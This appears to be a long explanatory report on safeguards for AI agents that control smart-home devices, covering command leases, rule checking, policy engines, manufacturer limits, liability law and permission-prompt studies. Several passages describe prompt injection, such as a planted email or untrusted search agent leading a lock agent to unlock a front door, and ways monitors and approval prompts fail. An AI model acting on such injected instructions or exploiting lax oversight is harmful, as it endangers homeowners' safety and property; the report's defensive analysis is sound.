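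A command with no end time can keep a device heating after it loses contact with its servers. On 20 October 2025, owners of Eight Sleep's heating and cooling mattress cover couldn't adjust it during an outage at Amazon Web Services because the app depended on Amazon's servers. One user said the bed had set his girlfriend's side to 110 °F (43 °C) and wouldn't turn down, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). *AWS outage left Eight Sleep smart beds overheating and stuck upright*, from the trade blog Cyberwarzone, says the beds generally stayed at the last setting they had received, but it doesn't give a basis for the claim. Eight Sleep didn't say how many customers were affected.

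Eight Sleep began releasing an "outage mode" the next day, which lets the app reach the bed over Bluetooth. This gives control back to a person who is awake and has a phone, but it doesn't make an old heating command expire, so it would do little for someone who slept through the outage or couldn't use the app. It also relies on working firmware. Engadget's *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs* reports that the company later had to offer free repairs or replacements for some older units after a firmware fault.

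Thermostats often handle a lost connection better. During a two-hour outage in March 2026, ecobee told customers that their thermostats would keep to their schedules, respond to manual changes and continue energy-saving events already in progress, according to IsDown's *Interruption to Thermostat Online Services* (2026). These events change the temperature temporarily, so the thermostat presumably stores their end time and then returns to its schedule. An agent's request for 23 °C could work the same way, so the house wouldn't go cold when the request expired.

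### Who should set the time limit

The agent should propose a duration because it has the details of the task, but it shouldn't make the final decision. If it misread "20 minutes" as "20 hours", the command it sent would still be valid.

The manufacturer is best placed to set the maximum time a valve can stay open, and the device should enforce it, since a timer on a server may be unreachable when it is needed. But a manufacturer doesn't know whether its valve waters a lawn or fills a tank in a basement, so it has to choose a maximum long enough for the customers who need the most water, perhaps two hours. The owner should be able to set a lower maximum, and the agent should not be able to raise it. The platform can then refuse an agent's command to open the valve if the command doesn't include a duration.

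Some jobs, such as filling a large pool, take longer than the limit. The agent could ask the owner to approve another period, which gives somebody a reason to check the water level. If the agent could renew the command by itself, the limit would still protect against a crash or a lost connection, but an agent that had misjudged the job would keep renewing the command.

Commands that close a valve should not expire on a timer. If an agent shuts the main water valve because of a burst pipe and the command expires after an hour, the valve reopens and the flood starts again. The valve should stay closed until somebody has looked at the pipe.

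## Checking automation rules and agent commands before they run

A rule that closes the main water valve when the floor gets wet can conflict with one that opens it to supply fire sprinklers. Software can look for such conflicts by checking a home's automation rules before the owner installs them, or by checking each command before it reaches a device. Researchers developed both methods for ordinary apps and have since adapted them to agents.

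### Two rules that shut off the sprinklers

Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018), in *Soteria*, describe two SmartThings apps that share a valve. One opens the valve when a detector reports smoke, so that the sprinklers get water, and closes it when the smoke clears. The other closes the valve when a moisture sensor gets wet. Each app is sensible by itself, but together they do this:

| Event | Smoke | Floor | Valve |
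|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | No | Dry | Closed |
| The detector reports smoke, and the first app opens the valve | Yes | Dry | Open |
| Sprinkler water reaches the sensor, and the second app closes the valve | Yes | Wet | Closed |

The valve then stays closed. SmartThings runs an app when a device's state changes, and the detector has been reporting smoke all along, so nothing makes the first app open the valve again.

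A program can only find this fault if somebody has written down what should have happened. "The sprinklers must come on in a fire" is too loose, because here they do come on. A better version is that if there is smoke and the valve is open, it must stay open until the smoke clears. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, that becomes:

□((smoke ∧ open) → ◯(open ∨ ¬smoke))

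The square means "always" and the circle means "in the next state". So whenever there is smoke and the valve is open, the valve must stay open in the next state unless the smoke has cleared. The last row of the table breaks this rule because there is still smoke and the valve is closed.

### How Soteria checks apps before installation

Soteria, the tool that Celik and colleagues built, looks for such sequences in four steps:

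1. It reads an app's source code and lists the app's devices, the events that start it and the commands it sends.
2. It turns the code into a model of states and the events that lead from one to another. The leak app has a sensor and a valve with two conditions each, so it has four states.
3. It merges the models of apps that share devices. Smoke, floor and valve give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, leaving out the alarm and the light that the first app also controls.
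4. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of states, either confirms a property or produces a sequence that breaks it.

Soteria can find the fault without modeling the fact that sprinklers wet floors, because the merged model allows the sensor to get wet at any time, including during a fire.

Representing every temperature and power reading would make the models far too large. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 readings have 4,500 combinations, so Soteria keeps only the values that matter to an app's code. If an app only sets the thermostat to 68 °F, the model needs two thermostat states, "68" and "anything else".

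Celik and colleagues tested 65 SmartThings apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated at least one, and all nine came from the community forum. The researchers attribute the clean record of the 35 official apps to SmartThings' manual review. They also tested 28 groups of apps that somebody might install together and found 11 more violations across three groups. These involved official apps that had passed individually, so a review that looks at one app at a time can't catch them. In one group, a change of the home's mode switched off the security system, a smoke detector and a heater.

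Building a model of an app with 180 states took about 17 seconds on a laptop, and checking a property took milliseconds. Both steps happen before installation, so they don't slow down the home.

Some people wanted the behavior that Soteria flagged as a violation. It flagged an app that sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, and a forum member explained that he used it to know when his Christmas tree needed water. Another said that lights switching on and off in an empty house could make it look occupied. Celik and colleagues reply that Soteria only presents possible violations, and the user decides whether they are harmful.

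### Properties that contradict each other

Soteria's published list has 30 properties for particular devices. One requires the water valve to close when a sensor detects a leak, but none requires it to stay open during a fire. A checker with only that list would allow the leak app to shut off the sprinklers. Adding the fire property creates a conflict when there is smoke and the floor is wet, because one property requires an open valve and the other a closed one. Somebody has to rank them, for example by requiring the valve to close on a leak unless there is smoke.

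The door has the same problem. One property on the list requires it to be locked while the occupants are asleep, and another requires it to be unlocked when there is smoke, so the two conflict in a fire at night.

Celik and colleagues accept that properties depend on the home, and that finding them is "often more art than science". Translating them into logic is also error-prone. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists ten smart-home rules in both words and formulas, and two of the pairs disagree. The wording of one rule requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, while the formula correctly says too dry. The wording of another requires the heater to be off when the room is too warm *and* nobody is home, while the formula says *or*. A checker that used this formula would require the heater to be off in any empty house, even if its pipes were about to freeze.

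Li and colleagues also tested whether the rules hold when an occupant changes settings. They simulated a room with seven devices, using weather records from 2018 to 2023, and checked the ten rules every simulated minute. Automation alone broke four of the rules. When a language model played the occupant and chose settings every half hour, violations of every rule became more frequent.

The researchers attribute this to unpredictable human behaviour, but much of it may come from the models' own mistakes. All three models (two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2) are several generations old, and one of the sample answers the researchers gave them as a guide treats a room at 0 °C as if it were already at 16 °C. The experiment probably resembles a home run by a weak agent more than one with people in it. It shows that rules that work well together can still fail when something other than the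 rules sends commands.

### Repairing automations that agents or owners write

Agents can also write automations. Home Assistant stores many of these as YAML text files, in which a misplaced indent can break a rule. *SmartHomeSecure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 190 forum discussions about such files. In that study, the best existing tool detected 14 of 129 faulty cases, and no tool repaired any.

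SmartHomeSecure first uses ordinary code to check a file and fix routine errors. It then gives the remaining errors to a language model, with strict instructions to change as little as possible. Wang and colleagues added the ordinary code after an early version, which relied only on the model, invented incorrect fixes.

The evaluation used 100 real Home Assistant files with inserted errors. Three of the four models, from the Llama and gpt-oss families, detected every error, and repair rates ranged from 87 to 93 percent. A manual check found no incorrect repairs among those counted as successful.

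All the inserted errors were syntax errors, such as bad indentation or missing quotation marks. The smoke rule and the leak rule have no such errors, so both would pass. Repairing a typo in a leak rule could even make a home less safe, because the rule would then be able to close the valve. It would be sensible to check a repaired rule against the others in the home before switching it on.

### Leases that expire

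Soteria can't check an agent's direct commands in advance because they don't appear in the agent's code, so they have to be checked at run time. IoTGuard, a system from 2019, already checks apps at run time and can block an unsafe action just before it happens.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HearthNet*, use leases for this. A lease is a short-lived authorisation for a particular command. HearthNet has a root agent that talks to the user and manager agents that each look after some of the devices. A manager can propose a command, but it needs a lease from the root agent to carry it out. For watering a garden, a lease might contain:

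| Part of the lease | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | The garden manager |
| Device | Irrigation valve |
| Operation and limits | Open, for at most 20 minutes |
| Version of the home's recorded state | The one in force at 6:00 |
| Version of the policy | The one in force at 6:00 |
| Expiry | 6:02 |
| Reason, for the record | Daily watering |

The device's control software rejects a command if its lease (a time-limited permission) is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the command or refers to an outdated state. If the command opens a valve, the expiry sets the latest time the valve may open but doesn't limit how long it stays open.

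Zhan and colleagues ran HearthNet on real devices with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and tried three situations:

- A user wrote "I'm working from home today", and the agents adjusted the lights and speaker and turned off the television. This worked in four of five attempts, typically in 8 seconds. In the fifth, an agent mistook one app icon for another.
- A scheduled evening routine tried to dim the lights while the work-from-home settings were active. The root agent noticed the conflict and kept the settings in all five attempts.
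- A manager restarted after a crash and repeated an old command. The system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, and it rejected no valid ones.

Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so nearly all the delay came from the language models.

Five attempts are very few, since a safeguard that worked only 55 percent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in 20 tries. This matters more for the conflict over the lights, which a language model resolved by judgement, than for the leases, where ordinary code compares times and version numbers and should give the same answer every time. The root agent kept the lighting because it treated it as the user's explicit request, but the user had said nothing about lights. The agents had chosen the brightness themselves, and the root agent gave their guess priority over a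 routine that somebody had presumably set up on purpose.

Leases would not keep the sprinklers on either. They stop commands based on outdated information, such as closing the valve for a leak that somebody has since repaired. In the fire, the readings of a wet floor and smoke are both current, so a lease to close the valve would be valid, and only a rule about smoke would stop the command. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents may crash but never act against the user, and they leave compromised agents to other defences.

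### Policy engines for tool calls

A policy engine checks each tool call against written rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. The blog post *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026) sketches such rules for an agent connected to Home Assistant, using a policy language called Cedar. The agent may control lights and heating but may never unlock doors or disarm the alarm. Another rule lets it heat the bedroom only from 6 p.m. and when somebody is home. These rules can treat locking and unlocking differently, which Home Assistant's exposure list cannot do. The post's author had not yet connected the design to a real home, and none of the sample rules limits the temperature.

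*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, an engine that checks where an instruction came from. It labels each tool by its sensitivity and the trustworthiness of its output, and records how information moves between tools and agents. In the paper's example, a web-search agent from an unverified source asks a trusted lock agent to unlock the front door. SEAgent traces the request back to the search agent and blocks it. It would have allowed the same command if the owner had asked the lock agent directly.

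On AgentDojo, a standard test that plants instructions in emails and other data, an unprotected agent followed them 39 percent of the time, while an agent protected by SEAgent never did. The rule check added 3 to 6 milliseconds in another test. SEAgent also stopped two legitimate tasks, in which an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would fix this, as Ji and colleagues say, but it would give up some of the protection because anybody can edit Wikipedia.

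The plumber could run into the same problem if the agent reads his email to find out when he is arriving and then tries to unlock the door. SEAgent would probably block the unlocking because outside text has influenced a sensitive command. That is inconvenient but defensible, since the engine can't distinguish a genuine email from a forged one.

SEAgent allows a command that no rule mentions, while the Cedar rules refuse it. This matters a great deal when the rules contain mistakes, as both sets appear to. One of SEAgent's printed rules misspells the label "integrity" as "integrality", presumably a misprint. The Cedar rule for the garage forbids an action called "garage.open_door", although the post's own list of Home Assistant actions has "cover.open_cover". A rule with the wrong name may never apply. SEAgent's default would then let the dangerous command run, while Cedar's would keep the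 garage shut unless another rule allowed the agent to open it. For locks, valves and heaters, refusing by default is clearly better, even if the owner has to add a rule for each new device.

### When the sensors are wrong

The sprinkler property refers to smoke, but a checker has only the smoke detector's reading. If the detector's battery is dead, the reading stays at "no smoke" even during a fire, so the valve can close and the checker reports no violation.

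False readings can also block actions that should run. *Childproofing the Control Plane* describes a rule that turned on the bedroom lights when somebody came in, unless the room was already occupied. One day the lights stayed off because the dog was in the room. This mistake matters little with lights, but the post's heating rule also depends on whether anybody is home. The agent may heat an empty house if the sensor counts a dog as a person, or refuse to heat an occupied one if the sensor misses somebody asleep.

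A checker can take some of this into account. One property on Soteria's list requires batteries to stay above a set level. A rule can require two different kinds of sensor, such as smoke and heat, to agree, and it can treat a silent sensor as "unknown" rather than "no". But this doesn't settle what to do with the valve when a reading is unknown.

### Blocking or asking

SEAgent can ask the user whether to run a command. The user can refuse (the default), allow it once or always allow that pattern. Always allowing a pattern creates a permanent exception, much like Claude's "always allow" option. All four rules that Ji and colleagues tested refuse commands outright, so their results don't show how people would answer. Zhou describes another option in a system called Trail, which declines an instruction when it has low confidence in its interpretation of what the user meant.

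During a fire there may be no time to ask. Suppose the detector reports smoke, the floor is wet, and an agent wants to close the valve. Keeping it open is right if there is a fire and wrong if a pipe has burst while somebody was burning toast. If *p* is the chance of a real fire, *W* the cost of the water damage and *F* the extra loss from a fire without sprinklers, the valve should stay open when:

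*p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*)

With $20,000 of water damage and a $500,000 fire loss, the threshold is just under 4 percent. The valve should therefore stay open even if nine out of ten alarms are false, and that is before counting the danger to people. The checker should block the command immediately, then ask whether there is a fire. Someone at home who can see that nothing is burning could close the valve, but it stays open if nobody answers.

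A delay in unlocking a door is usually acceptable, so the engine can ask first and refuse if nobody answers. Each rule needs its own default for when nobody responds, because a single setting for the whole home would be wrong for either the valve or the door.

### Tests without locks or valves

HearthNet's test home had lights, speakers, a camera and a television. Mistakes with these are mostly a nuisance, though a camera can affect privacy. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) say they left out critical devices to limit the risk. Their agents worked in a live Home Assistant system with a smart light and some dummy devices. Each agent had a restricted set of tools and a temporary access token that the owner could cancel at any time. When the researchers asked for information from off-limits parts of the system, the agent tried to get it with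 the tools it had and failed.

They also tested how well six models chose commands, but did not run the commands on real appliances. On difficult requests involving several devices, a Grok model with optimised instructions scored highest, at 90 percent. On 25 emergencies and breakdowns, including power cuts, disagreeing sensors and threats to life, no model averaged more than 49 percent. The second set is small, and the models are not the strongest of 2026, but a wrong command does the most harm in these situations.

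The scores don't measure harm, though. They use F1, which combines the share of the agent's commands that were correct with the share of the required commands that it sent. If a task needs four commands and the agent sends all four plus one extra, the score is:

2 × (4/5 × 4/4) / (4/5 + 4/4) ≈ 89 percent

The score is the same whether the extra command switches on a lamp or unlocks the front door.

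Leaving real locks and valves out of early tests is reasonable, because a wrong command could flood a house. Researchers could still test real hardware by fitting a lock to a door that leads nowhere or running a valve into a bucket. They could then count how many dangerous commands the agent proposed, how many the checker stopped, and how many necessary commands it stopped by mistake.

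## Manufacturers' limits on third-party control and users who work around them

A policy engine or a lease can block only commands that pass through it, and owners can often find another route to the device. Many manufacturers try to close those routes by refusing commands from software they haven't approved. Some do it because a remote command could start a fire or hurt somebody. In two public disputes, though, the companies complained about the load on their servers.

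### Two disputes over server traffic

Chamberlain makes garage door openers that owners can operate through its cloud service, myQ. In October 2023 it announced that it was blocking unauthorised apps. In *A Message About our Decision to Prevent Unauthorized Usage of myQ*, its chief technology officer, Phillips (2023), wrote that the block would make the service faster and more reliable for its more than 10 million users. According to a November update, 0.2 percent of users had generated more than half of all myQ traffic through such apps, at times enough to resemble an attack that floods a server with requests.

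If those figures are right, the average user of an unofficial app generated about 500 times as much traffic as the average user without one. That is plausible, because a person might open the app twice a day, while a home automation program may check every few seconds whether the door is shut. The statement doesn't mention injuries or any other safety reason.

Home Assistant's *Removal of MyQ integration* (2023) describes a commercial dispute with Chamberlain, which charges its official partners for the right to let myQ owners control their own garage doors. As an open-source project, Home Assistant couldn't afford a fee, and it also objected to one on principle. It had supported myQ since 2017, but for months Chamberlain had repeatedly blocked the connection and volunteers had repaired it. Home Assistant contacted the company in several ways, received no official response, and removed the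 integration on 6 December 2023.

Owners could still use Chamberlain's approved partners, but 9to5Mac reports that the company had already stopped selling a bridge to Apple's home platform, citing low sales. Home Assistant told owners to buy a ratgdo, an independent controller that attaches to the opener and works over the home network without Chamberlain's servers. One owner in a forum discussion, also called *Removal of MyQ integration*, found the ratgdo easy to set up and better than myQ.

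In January 2024, Haier's European company sent a legal notice to Andre Basche, who had developed a Home Assistant plug-in for its appliances. The plug-in could control ovens and induction hobs as well as air conditioners and fridges, according to Vumetric's *Haier hits Home Assistant plugin dev with takedown notice* (2024). Haier could therefore have objected on safety grounds, but it complained of economic harm.

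The company soon became friendlier. Its head of connected products, Morbello, wrote to Basche that Haier Europe supported open projects and was aligned with Matter. He said the plug-in had substantially increased calls to the Amazon servers Haier pays for, and proposed working together to reduce them. A commenter on Hackaday's *Haier Europe Eases Off on Legal Threat and Seeks Dialogue* (2024) understood that the plug-in checked for changes every five seconds, which would be 17,280 requests a day from one home.

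Basche (writing as Andre0512, 2024) said in *Takedown FAQ* that the Home Assistant team would join the talks. The two sides don't appear to have announced a final settlement, but people were still reporting faults on the project's GitHub page in June 2024.

The notice also prompted people to copy the code. A participant in the forum discussion *Haier hits Home Assistant plugin dev with takedown notice* reported about 200 copies within days, and GitHub later showed around 2,500. If Basche had deleted the original, anyone with a copy could have kept sending requests, and Haier would have lost the person best able to reduce the number of requests the plug-in sent.

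Both companies could have avoided most of the traffic by letting software reach the device over the home network. Haier's American business, which distanced itself from the notice, had offered such an interface for years under its GE Appliances brand, according to Hackaday.

### Home Connect's limits on starting ovens and hobs

Home Connect, the service for Bosch, Siemens, Neff and several related brands, does give safety reasons for its limits. Home Connect's *Remote start* sorts appliances into four levels:

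| Level | Appliances | What somebody must do at the appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Coffee machines, fridges, extractor hoods, a robot vacuum | Nothing once it is paired |
| Yellow | Mainly ovens | Press the remote start button each time; opening the door after the first 15 minutes cancels the permission |
| Orange | Washing machines, dryers, dishwashers | Press the button each time; opening the door always cancels the permission, though some models allow permanent remote start |
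| Red | Hobs | No act is enough |

The company wants to prevent accidents such as a pet getting trapped in an appliance or a child getting past the child lock. That may be why a washing machine is at a stricter level than an oven, even though the oven is the greater fire risk. Home Connect attributes the ban on starting hobs to local law and safety regulations.

Only a person at the appliance can grant permission to start it remotely, though software can withdraw that permission, according to Home Connect's *States*. The permission usually expires after 24 hours. An owner in the forum discussion *Home Connect (Bosch) Integration help* tried to restore the permission from Home Assistant after his oven had switched it off, but got an error.

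This is much stricter than UL 858, under which permission from one button press can last indefinitely, but the 15-minute allowance still leaves a risk. If somebody presses the button at 8:00 and a teenager puts a pizza box in the oven at 8:10, the permission remains active, and an agent can preheat the oven at 18:00 with the box inside. Home Connect intended the allowance for cooks checking on their food, so it could limit the allowance to times when the oven is hot.

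The limits that apply after the start are looser. Home Connect's *Programs and Options* gives 30 to 250 °C and 86,340 seconds as examples of an oven's temperature range and longest running time. That time is one minute short of a full day, so an agent that confused minutes with hours could leave an oven on overnight without sending an invalid value. A shorter maximum for remote starts, perhaps four hours, would be enough for most dinners, and somebody roasting meat overnight could set the longer time at the oven.

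Home Connect once reserved permission to control ovens and hobs for selected developers. It opened this permission to all apps in 2021, according to its *News & Updates*, but the physical limits remained. Home Assistant's *Home Connect* guide lists a remote start status for ovens but not for hobs. A company can be less strict about which software connects when the appliance itself still requires a button press.

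### Rules for developers

Home Connect also has written rules for how apps behave, because the button doesn't control that. Home Connect's *How it works* requires developers to tell the user whenever a program starts or stops, and to pass on error messages such as one about an open door. The company may block apps that send several requests a minute to one device. Developers are "strongly encouraged" to start programs only when the user does something, such as pressing a button. An agent that preheats the oven because it found a dinner party in the calendar would go against that advice without breaking a rule.

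Home Connect's *Developer Agreement*, from July 2018, prohibits bypassing security prompts on an appliance and sending commands that could injure people or damage property. Developers also need written approval to connect a voice assistant such as Alexa. The agreement is older than today's agents, so it is unclear whether this approval rule covers typed requests to Claude.

Home Connect reviews an app before its developer can offer it to other people. An app that works with only one account needs no review, so an owner could connect an unreviewed agent to their own oven. Paid apps with features that work only with Home Connect's brands also need written approval. This requirement has no obvious safety purpose, since a free app can heat the same oven.

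The EU's Data Act gives owners a right to their appliances' data, but it doesn't settle who may control the appliances. Since September 2025, it has let users obtain data from connected products or have the company share it with somebody else, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains. Home Connect's *About EU Data Act* offers users a record of events, such as program changes and errors, and pictures from built-in cameras, but doesn't mention sending commands. An owner could use this data to let an agent report that the oven is still on, but would still need Home Connect's ordinary permission for the agent to switch it off.

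### What an owner loses by replacing the app, cloud service or firmware

Basche's plug-in replaced only Haier's app. The appliances could not connect directly to other software, so every command still went through Haier's servers, which could check or refuse it. A ratgdo replaces both the app and the servers. Some owners go further and install custom firmware, which replaces the program inside the device.

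| What the owner replaces | Limits that may disappear | Limits that usually remain |
|---|---|---|
| App | Warnings and confirmation prompts on the phone | Checks on the servers, in the firmware and in the hardware |
| App and cloud service | Also PIN checks, account checks and rate limits on the servers | Checks in the firmware and in the hardware |
| Firmware | Also value limits, timers, lockouts after wrong codes, and any protective control that runs as software | Separate hardware, such as a mechanical cut-off or a microwave oven's door switches |

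A garage door with an independent controller should still reverse when it hits something, because the reversing mechanism is in the motor unit. The sound and light warning required before unattended closing is less certain. If the motor unit treats the new controller like a button on the garage wall, it may close the door without the warning, since a person at the wall can see the door. Owners should watch the door close on command before they let an agent close it.

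An independent controller can also add commands. Home Assistant notes that a ratgdo can lock out an opener's wired remotes, which myQ could not do. This is useful when a family goes on holiday. But an agent with access to every command could lock out the remotes by mistake, and the button might then not work for someone in the garage.

Custom firmware is the riskiest of the three changes because manufacturers increasingly use software for protective controls. The risk is small for a lamp, but if a heater's over-temperature cut-off is a program on the chip being reflashed, the new firmware could remove it along with the unwanted cloud connection, and the owner might not find out until the thermostat stuck. Replacing the firmware on a heater, oven or gas valve is unwise unless the owner knows that the protective controls are separate from the firmware.

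The owner may also stop receiving updates. A device that has lost contact with its maker would miss a repair like the one Nest sent to its smoke alarms. In its August 2025 terms of use for the app, Home Connect disclaims responsibility for damage that happens only because the owner failed to install an available update, provided it had explained the consequences. It also warns that work on an appliance during the warranty period may void the warranty. But a disconnected device also can't receive a faulty update like the one that stopped Samsung's refrigerators.

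Owners can remove some limits without outside software. Home Connect lets owners of certain appliances turn off manual confirmation in the settings, but warns that someone else in the household may have since changed what is inside the appliance. Anyone who connects an agent should leave the confirmation on.

### Who answers for a fire

If an agent starts an oven and the kitchen burns, liability in the European Union will depend partly on when the manufacturer placed the oven on the market. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older ovens remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software by itself was a product.

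Under the new directive, software counts as a product even when it runs on a distant server, so an injured person could bring a claim against the agent's developer as well as the oven's manufacturer. They would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. To decide whether a product was defective, a court considers how people could be expected to use it and which other products they might connect to it. A manufacturer that advertises its oven as working with agents would struggle to argue that an agent's command was unforeseeable.

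The directive also covers changes made after the sale. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it takes on the manufacturer's liability. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. The likely results for an oven fire vary a good deal with the cause:

| Cause of the fire | Who would probably answer under the directive |
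|---|---|
| The oven's cut-off fails | The oven's manufacturer |
| The agent turns "30 minutes" into "30 hours" | The agent's developer, if a court finds the agent defective |
| A company resells ovens with its own firmware, which leaves the element on | That company |
| An owner installs a volunteer's free firmware, which leaves the element on | Probably nobody, so the owner would need a claim under some other law |
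| A working oven heats a pizza box | Possibly nobody, unless a court decides the oven should have required a check at the door |

A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, for example because they didn't install an update that would have prevented it. The fault of someone they are responsible for, which might include a teenager, can also count. Turning off a manual confirmation after reading a warning could well count as fault, but asking an agent to make dinner probably shouldn't, at least if the developer advertised it for that.

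Companies can't use their terms to escape this liability. Home Connect's app terms and developer agreement both leave product liability law unaffected. The contract matters more for claims outside that law. Under the app's terms, Home Connect accepts unlimited liability for gross negligence, and for injuries even when its negligence was slight. If slight negligence caused a kitchen fire that hurt nobody, the company would be liable only if it had breached an essential duty, and then only for foreseeable, typical damage.

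American law varies by state, but manufacturers generally have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee. Two decisions of New York's highest court show how this can apply when somebody has removed a safeguard. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for the worker's injury. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), which involved a meat grinder with its guard removed, the court held that a manufacturer that isn't liable for the design may still have a duty to warn people about the danger of a modification it can foresee.

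Those cases concerned factory and shop machines, but the reasoning could extend to a smart heater. A manufacturer that knows thousands of owners have installed custom firmware would find it hard to call the practice unforeseeable. It might avoid liability for the missing cut-off but still be liable for failing to warn owners that custom firmware removes it.

### Who answers for a burglary

A burglary is harder to fit into product liability. If a planted email causes an agent to unlock the front door, the lock has carried out a valid command, so it is difficult to call the lock defective. It is easier to argue that the agent was defective. If a court agreed, the thief's role wouldn't reduce the developer's liability under the EU directive.

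The victim might still recover little. The directive covers damaged or destroyed property, and a stolen laptop may be neither. The claim would then rest on the contract with the agent's developer or on national negligence law. The owner could have trouble with that claim too if they had given the agent their PIN or chosen to always allow its commands.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates the security of connected products. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act classes smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors, alarm systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home as "important" products. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow recognised standards or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise,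 an outside body must do it. An ordinary connected oven isn't in this category, although it can do more damage than a baby monitor.

The Act will require manufacturers to protect products against unauthorised access and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. This should make it harder for a stranger to open a lock, but it does little to limit an agent the owner has authorised. The Act could still help a victim in court, because the liability directive lets a court presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

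### The case for closed interfaces

A manufacturer that controls the only route to a device can react to a problem within hours. If an agent began sending ovens the wrong temperature, Home Connect could block that app for every household at once. Nobody could block thousands of independent controllers this way, and their owners may not hear about the problem. The manufacturer also has a good reason to be careful, because an injured person is likely to sue it first.

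Closed interfaces also protect people who had no say in whether an appliance was opened to outside control. One member of a household may install a plug-in and understand its risks, while the others know only about the oven's own controls. Home Connect requires users who connect an outside service to inform the appliance's other users and get their consent to the data sharing. A volunteer's plug-in may have no such rule, so a visiting grandparent might use the oven without being told about the change or consenting to it.

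The case for limiting third-party control is strongest for locks and garage doors. A lock can't tell whether the person at the door should be let in, so the important checks happen on servers and phones rather than through a button press on the device, as an oven can require. If a garage door owner switches from myQ to a ratgdo and connects an agent through Home Assistant's default settings, the agent can open the door. Google's PIN rule wouldn't apply because the command wouldn't go through Google.

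### The case for owners' control

Owners reply that they have paid for the device and should decide what operates it. Their best argument is that a device can outlast the company's support for it. An oven may last fifteen years, but Home Connect can end a user's agreement with six weeks' notice, or less if it discontinues the app. It can also generally withdraw connections to outside services without warning. An owner with a local interface can keep using the device after the company stops supporting it, and during an outage like the one that left Eight Sleep's customers unable to adjust their beds.

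Shutting off an interface can also make homes less safe. The people Chamberlain blocked were unlikely to go back to pressing a button, and Home Assistant directed them to a controller that Chamberlain has no influence over. If the company had offered a local interface, it could have kept the traffic off its servers and built the door-closing warning into every command.

Letting owners control their appliances is therefore the better default when the safety limits work inside the device. A manufacturer could publish a local interface to an oven without making it less safe, as long as the oven still required the button press, cancelled the permission when the door opened and limited the running time. For locks and garage doors, the manufacturer should require the owner to approve each opening on a phone or at a keypad, and the device should verify that approval itself. Software that bypassed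 the company's servers would then still need the owner's approval.

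## Evidence on ignored prompts and disabled safety devices

Requiring the owner to approve every request to open a door protects the house only if the owner reads the prompts. The most detailed figures on how people respond to such prompts come from programming, where agents ask permission before running commands or changing files.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent.

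Neither figure measures how carefully people read the prompts. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who catches nine out of ten harmful requests and approves everything else would approve 99.91 percent of requests, compared with 100 percent for someone who never looks. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of prompts, which in this example would be 30 times the number of harmful requests, so most rejections would be of harmless ones.

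Anthropic thinks many users approve permission prompts by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This gives some support to its view, but people may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, which is less likely with a command to list files.

A better test is to plant a request that any attentive person should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one ordinary permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it.

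The testers had no code of their own at risk, so some may not have cared much what they approved. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automatic reviewer the default. But even if people were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

### The effect of repetition

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Some of the drop may also arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they account for more of the later responses.

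Repetition can't explain most of the failures, though. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. In the survey, 48 percent said they read prompts carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's test suggests that people may overstate how careful they are.

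Some of the survey's results are more encouraging for prompts about locks and ovens. About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. An owner who rarely sees a request to unlock the door might therefore notice one.

Salerno and colleagues cite research from before AI agents in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. They also cite earlier studies of Android permissions that found limited attention and comprehension. An agent's request can be harder to judge than an Android permission because the user has to decide both whether the action is safe and whether it belongs to the task they gave the agent.

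### Fewer prompts don't guarantee more attention

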